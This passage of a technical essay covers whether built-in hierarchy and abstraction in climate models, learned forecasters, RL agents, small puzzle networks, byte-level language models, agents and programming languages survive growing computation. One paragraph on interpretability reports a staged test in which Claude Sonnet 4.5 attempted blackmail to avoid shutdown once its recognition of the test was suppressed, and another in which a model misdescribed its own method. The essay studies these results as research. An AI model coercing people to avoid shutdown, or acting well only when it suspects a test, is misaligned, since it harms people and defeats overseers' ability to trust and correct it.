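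Even a one-kilometre grid takes a lot of computing when it covers the whole planet. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke and colleagues (2025) simulated the atmosphere, ocean and land on a 1.25-kilometre grid. Using 20,480 processors on the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, they simulated about 146 days of climate per day of computing. At that speed, simulating a century would take more than eight months, and climate scientists usually need many such runs to separate trends from chance.

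### Learned forecasts on coarse grids

Forecasters have also started to use neural networks that are coarser than their existing models. These networks learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes, without solving the equations of physics. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses cells about 28 kilometres wide and advances the forecast in six-hour steps. It produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the leading conventional model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

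The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional model, put its own learned model into regular service in February 2025. In July 2025 it added a version that makes many forecasts at once to show how uncertain they are. The learned models use cells about 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 kilometres in the conventional model, so they have about a twelfth as many columns. The conventional model also takes 48 steps of seven and a half minutes to cover the six hours that the learned one covers in one step. The centre reports that the learned models are up to 20 per cent more accurate on some measures and use about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

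The American weather service followed in December 2025 with a version of GraphCast that it had trained further. The agency says that a 16-day forecast uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources its conventional model needs, but that the first version is worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones.

These models drop both the hand-written parameterisations and the equations around them. They keep the coarse grid and take longer time steps. The network learns the average effect of the missing detail from data, which can work better than a hand-designed formula. Training the network takes a lot of computation, so in this case more computing power produced a better abstraction instead of removing one.

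Forecasts can lose detail through the way a model is trained, as well as through coarse cells. Many early learned models, including GraphCast, were trained to minimise the average squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 millimetres for each town has a total squared error of 200. A forecast of all 20 millimetres for one town has an error of zero if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. The blurred forecast scores better although it describes weather that can't happen. Newer models avoid this by producing several sharp forecasts, some with the storm over one town and some over the other.

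Learned models are also moving to finer grids for short forecasts. In January 2026 the chip maker Nvidia released one that predicts local storms up to six hours ahead from satellite and radar images, and said the model outperformed conventional ones on short-range rain forecasts.

Learned models for global forecasting still depend on the detailed models. Most train on a reconstruction of past weather that the European centre made by combining observations with its conventional model. They usually start each forecast from an estimate of the present weather made the same way. Small errors grow chaotically, which limits their forecasts as it does any others.

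Learned weather models are also less reliable when the weather has no close precedent. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, compared GraphCast and other learned models with the European centre's conventional model on record heat, cold and wind. The conventional model was consistently more accurate. The learned models tended to underestimate temperatures during record heat, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin.

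## Built-in hierarchy against flat learners

In the learned weather models, patterns that a network found in data replaced formulas that people had written. Designers of AI systems can likewise build in a hierarchy, such as a planner above a controller, or train a flat system and let it form whatever structure helps. If built-in layers mainly make up for a shortage of computation, flat systems should catch up as more computation becomes available.

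### Why hierarchy helped robots

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compared hierarchical and flat agents on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor in one task and push a block out of its way or to a target in the others. In the best hierarchical system, an upper network picked a target position every ten steps and a lower network moved the joints to reach it. The designers fixed the two levels and the use of positions as subgoals, while the networks learned which positions to choose and how to walk. Over ten million training steps, the hierarchical agents did well and the flat ones made almost no progress.

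In a fully observed Markov decision process, a flat policy can be as good as any other, so the flat agents must have missed a good policy that was available to them. To find out why, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow took 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. If hierarchy helped because target positions are easier to learn from than joint movements, the shadow should have lagged behind. When it learned from the rewards of three steps at a time, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. Most of hierarchy's advantage therefore came from better exploration.

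Choosing actions for several steps at a time makes exploration more effective. A hiker who randomly picks east or west before every step is typically about 10 steps from the start after 100 steps. A hiker who picks a direction only once every ten steps is typically about 32 steps away.

Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents this benefit directly. In one method, an agent learning the task took turns with an agent learning to reach random positions. In another, five agents all learning the task took turns at random. Each method matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks, and both usually did better when an agent kept control for several steps. These agents still needed a form of abstraction in time while they gathered experience, but each learned policy chose joint movements directly.

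The experiments covered only four tasks and a few kinds of hierarchy, and they didn't test whether an agent can reuse skills in new tasks. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) consider such reuse the main advantage of abstract actions. To reuse the skill of unlocking a door, an agent also needs a state abstraction that ignores details such as the door's colour and the key's shape. In the paper's experiments, which date from 2021 or earlier, skills learned from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in unfamiliar tasks.

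### OpenAI Five and the bitter lesson

OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, showed how far a flat agent could get with a lot of computation. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second, and the system acted every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 choices per character. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long tasks to require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. OpenAI Five instead used a standard learning algorithm and a network with memory that chose each character's actions directly. After ten months of training, it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

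People still supplied some abstractions. OpenAI's engineers scripted certain decisions, such as which items to buy, and rewarded the system for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold and destroying towers. These rewards probably mattered a lot. The discount factor reached 0.9997 per step, so a reward five minutes away counted for about half its full value. At the start of a 20,000-step game, a reward for winning would have counted for about 0.25% of its full value.

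The system may also have learned some hierarchy of its own. OpenAI researchers later predicted some of its subgoals from its internal state minutes before it carried them out.

In March 2019 Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on 70 years of AI research. He argued that methods that make good use of growing computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In his examples, which include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

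In the essay, Sutton argues against layers that people design by hand, not against abstraction itself. He recommends building in only general methods that can discover complex structure. An agent that finds useful options through experience would fit this advice, unlike one with a hand-written skill for crossing bridges. Sutton helped to define options and has continued to work on agents that create their own.

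*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, reviews methods by which an agent can find temporal structure for itself. It classifies them by the data and assumptions they need.

Flat sequence models can also learn skills that serve as options. In December 2025 Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues at Google described a model that had learned to predict behaviour one action at a time in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. They added a second network that steered the model by changing its internal activity. Each steering signal worked much like an option, producing a meaningful sequence of actions, and the second network learned when to switch to the next signal. By exploring with these signals, the agent learned tasks with rare rewards that standard reinforcement learning on single actions failed to learn. The researchers designed the second network, but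 the skills it used had developed in the flat model.

### Two speeds for solving puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a network with built-in layers that attracted wide attention because it did well on hard puzzles despite its small size. HRM has two modules, inspired by fast and slow processes in the brain. The low-level module updates its state several times while the high-level state stays fixed. The high-level module then updates once, which gives the low-level module a new context. After a few such cycles, the network reads an answer from the high-level state. It can then feed both states back in and refine the answer, for up to 16 passes in all.

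HRM has 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. One test was ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, a much larger language model from OpenAI.

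ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, investigated where this performance came from in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on a set of hidden tasks. ARC Prize then replaced its two modules with an ordinary Transformer, the standard network for language models, and kept the number of parameters and the rest of the training the same. The Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The two were equal with one pass. HRM did better with more passes, but its lead narrowed again as the number of passes grew.

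Repeated refinement mattered much more than the two modules. Compared with one pass, two passes raised HRM's score by 13 points and eight doubled it. The narrowing gap fits the idea that more computation can replace built-in layers. However, ARC Prize points out that HRM used more computation than the Transformer, so HRM's remaining lead may not come from its hierarchy at all.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps two states, which she interprets as a current answer and a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad six times, then the answer once. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and it won first prize for papers in that year's ARC Prize contest, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Both small models scored below a system built on the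 far larger model Grok-4, which Jolicoeur-Martineau lists at 79.6 per cent.

She tested variations of TRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 training examples.

| Version | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM | 87.4 |
| TRM with separate high-level and low-level networks | 82.4 |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6 |
| TRM with one state | 71.9 |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5 |

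Merging the two networks gained five points. TRM gained much more from correcting errors across a full cycle of seven updates during training, a change unrelated to hierarchy. To save memory, HRM's training corrects errors using only the last update of each module. With this shortcut, TRM did hardly better than HRM.

TRM also uses more computation per answer, applying 42 layers per pass compared with HRM's 24. That doesn't explain its whole lead, because a version with only 12 layers per pass still solved 73.7 per cent of the puzzles. The lead grew when both models repeated their cycles more often, from about 17 points at the shallowest setting to about 25 to 27 points at the deeper settings where a comparison was possible. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that reusing a small network saves parameters but saves much less computation when the model is in use.

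Jolicoeur-Martineau says that TRM needs no hierarchy, but its design still has a fast state and a slow one, and it did worse with only one state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) argue in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* that a slowly changing answer helps because it makes memorising harder. In their runs, a plain one-state model solved more than 99 per cent of its training puzzles but only 52 to 57 per cent of new ones, so it had largely memorised the examples.

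Their own model has one state and one update rule, but it keeps the difference in speed. Each number in the state is a running average of the network's outputs. The fastest numbers hold only the latest output, while the slowest replace about 2 per cent of their value at each update. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. With the same number of parameters and the same computation per pass as TRM, it scored 3.8 points higher on Sudoku-Extreme and did equally well on mazes. On ARC-AGI-1 it beat TRM's published score by 5.4 points.

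If Glass and colleagues are right, the slow level helps in these puzzles because training data is scarce, not because computation is. More computation alone would leave that reason in place, as it would for the group averages in the hiker's forest. But the benefit doesn't require separate planning and working modules.

Other follow-ups mostly support the view that repetition matters more than a planner above a worker. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five networks over 16 passes. HRM and a flat network that reuses its layers both moved steadily closer to the right solution, while the networks without repetition still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) added another level to HRM, TRM and a third model and found no consistent improvement. The computing budget was so small that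 every version solved almost no puzzles, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit.

*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compared flat and two-speed language models of about 1.2 billion parameters that reuse the same layers many times. The two-speed network reached an average error of 4.18 nats in predicting the next piece of text, much lower than the flat network, which stayed at about 7.6 nats in five separate runs.

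An error of 7.6 nats is what a model would get by guessing evenly among 2,000 possibilities, so the flat network had learned very little. It may have failed because this kind of network is hard to train, not because language needs two speeds. The two-speed hierarchy did better than this flat network but didn't beat the standard flat design, an ordinary Transformer, which doesn't reuse its layers. In a separate comparison with equal training settings, the Transformer reached 4.70 nats and a two-speed network reached 4.90.

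### Learning where to divide a text

Language models usually read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and other common strings. A separate program chooses the list of tokens before training. A flat model could read bytes instead, with roughly one byte per English letter, but it would have to process four or five times as many units.

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, present H-Net, which learns its own way to group bytes. It works in four steps:

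1. A small encoder reads every byte.
2. A routing module compares neighbouring positions and starts a new chunk where they differ enough.
3. A large main network processes one unit per chunk.
4. A small decoder combines the result with details from the encoder and predicts the next byte.

The main network can itself be an H-Net, which adds another level. The designers choose the number of levels and a target average chunk size, and the model learns where to put the boundaries. Byte-level details go directly from the encoder to the decoder, so the main network doesn't have to preserve every letter.

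Hwang and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and adjusted their sizes so that each used about the same computation per byte. The table gives average accuracy on seven language tests for the smaller of two budgets.

| Model | How it groups bytes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Transformer | No groups | 44.1 |
| Flat Mamba-2 | No groups | 44.3 |
| H-Net | Every six bytes | 51.6 |
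| Transformer on tokens | Fixed list of tokens | 53.3 |
| H-Net | At spaces and similar characters | 53.4 |
| H-Net, one level | Learned | 53.6 |
| H-Net, two levels | Learned | 55.5 |

The flat models did badly because they had to run their whole network on every byte. With the same computation as the two-level H-Net, they could have only about 200 million parameters, compared with its 870 million. Giving a flat Transformer more than twice the computation, so that its attention could cover all the preceding text, raised its score only to 44.3.

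A model with one learned level did little better than one that starts a chunk at each space, and it mostly put its boundaries at spaces too. The two-level model sometimes grouped words that belong together, like "such as". Learning the boundaries helped more where people have no good rule. In Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, the two-level model used 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.748 for the version that relies on space-like characters. On computer code, which has plenty of spaces, the two were almost equal.

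The learned hierarchy's lead over the token-based Transformer grew slightly with more computation, from 2.2 points to 2.7. With the larger budget, the two-level H-Net scored 58.2 and the Transformer 55.5. The H-Net was worse early in training but overtook the Transformer after 30 billion bytes of text, and its lead then kept growing. These are still small models, with at most 1.6 billion parameters, and Hwang and colleagues tested the flat byte models only with the smaller budget. Both flat models and deeper hierarchies might do better with far more computation.

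### Agents that summarise and delegate

Language models also work as agents that search the web or write software over hundreds of steps. A long task can produce more text than fits in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Many agents therefore replace the older part of their history with a summary, which is a state abstraction applied to histories.

An agent can also delegate part of the task to a sub-agent, which has its own context window and returns a short report. A sub-agent resembles an option, since it carries out many actions that the main agent never sees. Suppose ten sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens and return 1,500. The main agent then reads 15,000 tokens instead of 500,000. A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten separate readings need about a tenth as many comparisons as one reading of all 500,000 tokens.

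The loss from summarising depends on the task. Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, asked models about details from earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 94.4 per cent of the questions correctly with the full conversation and 78.6 per cent with only summaries of the sessions. The newer GPT-4o mini answered 98.0 and 88.0 per cent correctly. The conversations had only about 60 messages, so they fit easily in a longer context window, which makes the summaries unnecessary here.

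Software agents seem to lose much less. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer et al., 2025) tested agents on 500 real software repairs. One agent, based on the model Qwen3-Coder, solved 53.8 per cent with its full history and 54.8 per cent when the program hid old outputs, such as the contents of files the agent had already read. Hiding them roughly halved the cost. Summaries written by a language model gave similar accuracy but no further saving. The one-point difference is only five repairs and could easily be chance, but the similar scores suggest that the agent no longer needed most old output. The agent can also reopen a file if it matters again, whereas a model answering from a chat summary can't recover what the summary left out.

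Longer context windows have reduced the need for summaries in short tasks but haven't ended their use. GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens in 2020, and by 2024 some models could read a million. But in a 2025 study by the software company Chroma, 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. People have also given agents longer tasks. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model trained to compress its own history and continue in a fresh window. The model thus learned part of a skill that designers had previously supplied through instructions.

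Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with sub-agents did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its internal research test. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on a public web-search test. Much of the benefit of sub-agents may therefore come from the extra computation they allow rather than from the division into layers.

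Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same tools and token budgets. Across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, the results depended heavily on the task. A central coordinator improved performance by about 81 per cent in financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts. In a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. This agrees with planning theory, in which layers save little when the parts interact strongly.

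They also found that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task. So on a fixed task, a more capable model benefits less from a team. But more computation can also make larger teams practical. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to create sub-agents and what to assign them. It can run up to 100 sub-agents at once, which Moonshot says makes it up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

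## What large neural networks represent as they grow

A flat network can form high-level concepts that its designers did not build into it. A larger network should rely on these concepts less if networks form them only because they lack room to store every detail, but it may rely on them as much or more if they help in other ways. Researchers have begun to test this by looking inside trained networks.

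### Finding concepts in a network

Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, the activity of its units. A single unit is usually hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. The common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over several units. For example, two units could represent "river", "bridge" and "camp" as three directions 120 degrees apart. The directions interfere with one another, so this works only if the concepts seldom occur together. Researchers call a direction that represents a concept a "feature".

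In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, each active only occasionally. They labelled features by reading the texts that activate them, traced how features influence one another, and checked the results by changing activity in the original model.

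The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas on the path from Dallas to its answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. It was therefore using "Texas" as an intermediate step rather than only recalling a memorised answer, although a more direct path operated alongside it.

The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems the researchers examined, features for a possible final word became active before the model began the line. When the researchers inserted a final word they chose themselves into 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. A rhyme chosen in advance works like the hiker's subgoals, and the model learned to use it without a built-in planner.

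The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and their examples come from that quarter. The results show that the model uses high-level concepts, but not how much of its computation depends on them.

### Concepts shared between languages

The best evidence about size comes from the same study, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model responded with a synonym in the language of the prompt.

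To measure how much a model's features overlap between languages, Anthropic's researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the features that each version activated. If a paragraph activates 200 features in English and 200 in French, with 100 in common, the overlap is 100 out of 300, or a third. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, but those in the middle layers overlapped much more. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

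The larger model had more room for separate English, French and Chinese versions of "small", yet more of its features worked across languages. We would expect the opposite if networks shared concepts only to save space. Scarce data may explain the sharing better. A model that stores knowledge in a shared form can learn something from an English text and use it in Chinese, just as the hiker could apply lessons from one part of the marsh to another.

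But this is a single comparison, and the two models may differ in their training as well as their size. The larger model is also still biased towards English, because its shared features have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

### A small store of concepts

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method called the Jacobian lens to study newer and larger Claude models. It estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the chance of each word in the model's vocabulary appearing now or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a direction for each word. The most active directions at a given point in a text correspond to the concepts the model is ready to mention, whether or not it mentions them.

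About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the network's activity. Gurnee and colleagues compare the directions to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.5.

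The researchers also tested whether the small store, or workspace, helps produce the network's answers or only reflects computation done elsewhere. They built a fuller representation of each intermediate concept and split it into the part inside the workspace, about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the workspace part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when they held the workspace part fixed.

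Other tasks hardly depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the most active workspace directions, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the strongest version of the test it failed nearly all the two-step questions.

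The workspace can hold only a few items at a time, and categories help the model use this limited space. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the workspace at a time. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after it had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category rather than remembering the individual words.

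These results suggest that a large network can process a great deal of detail and also keep a compact store of high-level concepts for flexible reasoning. With such a store, the network can work out a result once and use it for many purposes. For example, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across a wider set of such tests, though, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention.

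The study provides less evidence about the effects of size. Swaps worked more often in Sonnet than in Haiku, but no more often in Opus than in Sonnet, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace changes as models grow. The lens finds only concepts that can be named in about one word, and some of its results are word lists the researchers can't interpret. Outside evidence is limited so far, though Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article about the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

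### Whether different networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares networks that learn from pictures with networks that learn from text to see whether they converge on a shared model of reality as they grow.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it finds the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. It does the same for the caption with the language model, then counts how many items appear in both lists, so three shared items give a score of 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly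 to one another.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. A wider network describes each item with more numbers, which leaves more room for chance agreement. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the best match between the deeper networks is likely to be higher by chance alone.

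Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The networks still represented the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours differed from one network to another.

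Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarser than it looks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a set of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In a much larger set, a vision model might match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When they increased the set to 15 million items, the score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

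A larger set makes a high score harder for any two models to reach, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the items. The two kinds of model therefore represent broad categories similarly but differ in detail.

In another test, six language models agreed closely on how to order items within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision models also agreed well with each other, so the detail isn't just noise. Longer captions brought language and vision models into closer agreement, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

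Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether stronger ones are still becoming more like vision models. Agreement with vision models levelled off among recent language models when the researchers measured strength with tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it kept rising somewhat when they used tests closer to predicting text. They compared each language model with fixed vision models, so they didn't test what happens when both kinds grow together.

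This evidence better fits the earlier suggestion that networks are finding the same useful abstractions than the idea that they are approaching the ground level. It gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support for broad categories, although Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data would also lead us to expect agreement on those categories.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are converging to, and that the link between performance and similarity appears only when researchers compare neighbours. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), similarity measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is hard to interpret cases where networks agree locally but disagree globally.

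*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a network is shown a horse, and also when it is shown a cow in poor light. The pattern might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "horse or dimly lit cow". Even if two networks shared the pattern exactly, comparing them wouldn't show which of these it represents.

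### Clearer concepts or alien ones

As networks grow, their concepts might also become less familiar to people. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a conjecture by Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research and one of Lindsey's co-authors. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones use confused concepts because they can't fully represent the right ones. Concepts become clear as models approach human ability. Models beyond that level learn concepts that work better than human ones and are increasingly alien.

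The comparison of languages is consistent with this conjecture. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has clearer concepts than a smaller model, both may be on the part of the curve where clarity is still rising. Most tasks in these studies, such as naming a state capital, also create little need for new concepts.

One argument against the conjecture is that a system would add new concepts to the familiar ones without replacing them. Engineers still use Newton's laws, although physicists have a more accurate theory, because the extra accuracy rarely matters. A very capable system might likewise model individual neurons for one purpose and still think about people and groups for another. But this argument assumes the system has a reason to save computation.

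Even Claude 3.5 Haiku has some concepts that people don't normally use. To add 36 and 59, it works out in parallel that the sum is near 92 and that it ends in 5, then combines the two to get 95. One feature involved responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The answer, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. The feature has no everyday name, but it isn't a truly alien concept, because people can understand it once they see what it does.

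Researchers could test the two views by training networks of different sizes on the same data, including tasks where the largest ones far surpass people, and measuring how well people predict each network's behaviour from the features they have labelled. The predictions should keep improving with network size if concepts simply become clearer, but should improve and then get worse if Olah is right. Researchers would also have to rule out inadequate tools as the cause of worse predictions, since a larger network may need a larger set of features to describe it. If an unexplained feature has the same effect in many contexts, it is more likely to be a real concept than noise.

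Brain recordings offer another possible test. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the representation that networks are converging on, models should become more like brains as they grow. If Olah's conjecture is right, the similarity might instead peak and then decline.

The answer matters to people who want to check what an AI system is doing. In one staged test by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As the model read them, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and related concepts, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Reading its concepts helped to show that it behaved well partly because it recognised a test. The lens names concepts with ordinary words, so it would be much less useful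 if the most capable systems reasoned with concepts that have no such names. Asking the system may not help either. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in schools, which was not the method it had used.

None of these networks can show what an agent with unlimited computation would do. Each has a fixed number of units and layers and has learned from a finite amount of data, most of it produced by people. Larger models also usually learn from more data, so it is hard to isolate the effect of computation. Even Opus 4.5 has to use the same units for many concepts, while an unlimited agent could keep a separate version of every concept for every language, or track every detail without concepts. If Olah's curve is right, a trend between two limited models might reverse in larger ones.

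## What layered programming environments show

Researchers have been able to look inside large language models for only a few years, but programmers have been building layers of abstraction since the 1940s. Computers have since become many millions of times faster, and programmers have kept adding layers between themselves and the machine. If layers only made up for a shortage of computation, we would expect programmers to have removed some by now.

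### From machine code to English

A processor runs machine code, a sequence of numbers that stand for small operations, such as adding two values or jumping to another part of the program. Assembly language, the first layer above machine code, gives these operations short names. A program translates the names into numbers, but the programmer still chooses nearly every operation.

Fortran, which IBM released in 1957 for its 704 computer, hid much more. Scientists could write formulas almost as they appear in a textbook, and a compiler (a program that translates one programming language into another, usually lower-level, one) generated the machine instructions. John Backus, who led the project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that earlier systems of this kind slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. His team believed that programmers might reject Fortran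 if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program appreciably faster. The team admits that a single job chosen by the system's builders is seldom a good measure.

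A year later, *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reported figures from wider use. On average, one Fortran statement produced seven machine instructions, not counting subroutines. The resulting programs were about as long and as fast as hand-written ones. A contract programming company found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much to produce with Fortran.

The Fortran compiler could produce efficient code for stepping through a list only if the programmer wrote the loop with a DO statement. The compiler was itself layered. Its early stages produced a program for an imaginary machine with unlimited index registers, which are small stores that help a program step through lists. A later stage fitted that program to the 704's three index registers.

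Later languages hid more of the machine. C, from the early 1970s, let programmers move an operating system from one kind of computer to another. Java and Python, from the 1990s, reclaim unused memory automatically. Frameworks supply large ready-made parts of a program, such as login pages. Since the early 2020s, language models have been able to write programs from descriptions in English. *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* calls abstraction a licence to forget, because each layer lets programmers stop thinking about the ones below.

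### What layers were meant to do

In 1968 Edsger Dijkstra described an operating system his team had built in layers at the technical university in Eindhoven. The lowest layer shared the processor among several programs, so the team could write every higher layer as if each program had a processor to itself. The next layer managed memory, and the ones above it handled the operator's console and other devices.

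Dijkstra wanted layers so that the system could be checked, and his team tested each layer before adding the next. *The structure of the “THE” multiprogramming system*, a commentary on the system, explains that a designer can prove one level correct by assuming that the level below is correct. If three layers each have 100 states to test, testing them separately takes 300 tests, but a system without layers could need a million, one for every combination. Dijkstra reported that testing revealed only trivial coding errors, about one for every 500 instructions.

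In 1972 David Parnas compared how easily two designs for a program that makes an alphabetical index of titles could be changed. The first design had one module for each step of the work, such as reading or sorting the titles. In the second, each module hid one decision that the designers might later change, such as how to store the titles in memory. Changing the storage format meant rewriting every module of the first design but only one module of the second.

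Parnas also saw that the second design could run slowly, because its modules would call one another constantly. He suggested that a tool could insert the code of one module directly into another. Programmers would then still work with separate modules, even though the program the machine ran would not be divided into them.

### What layers cost

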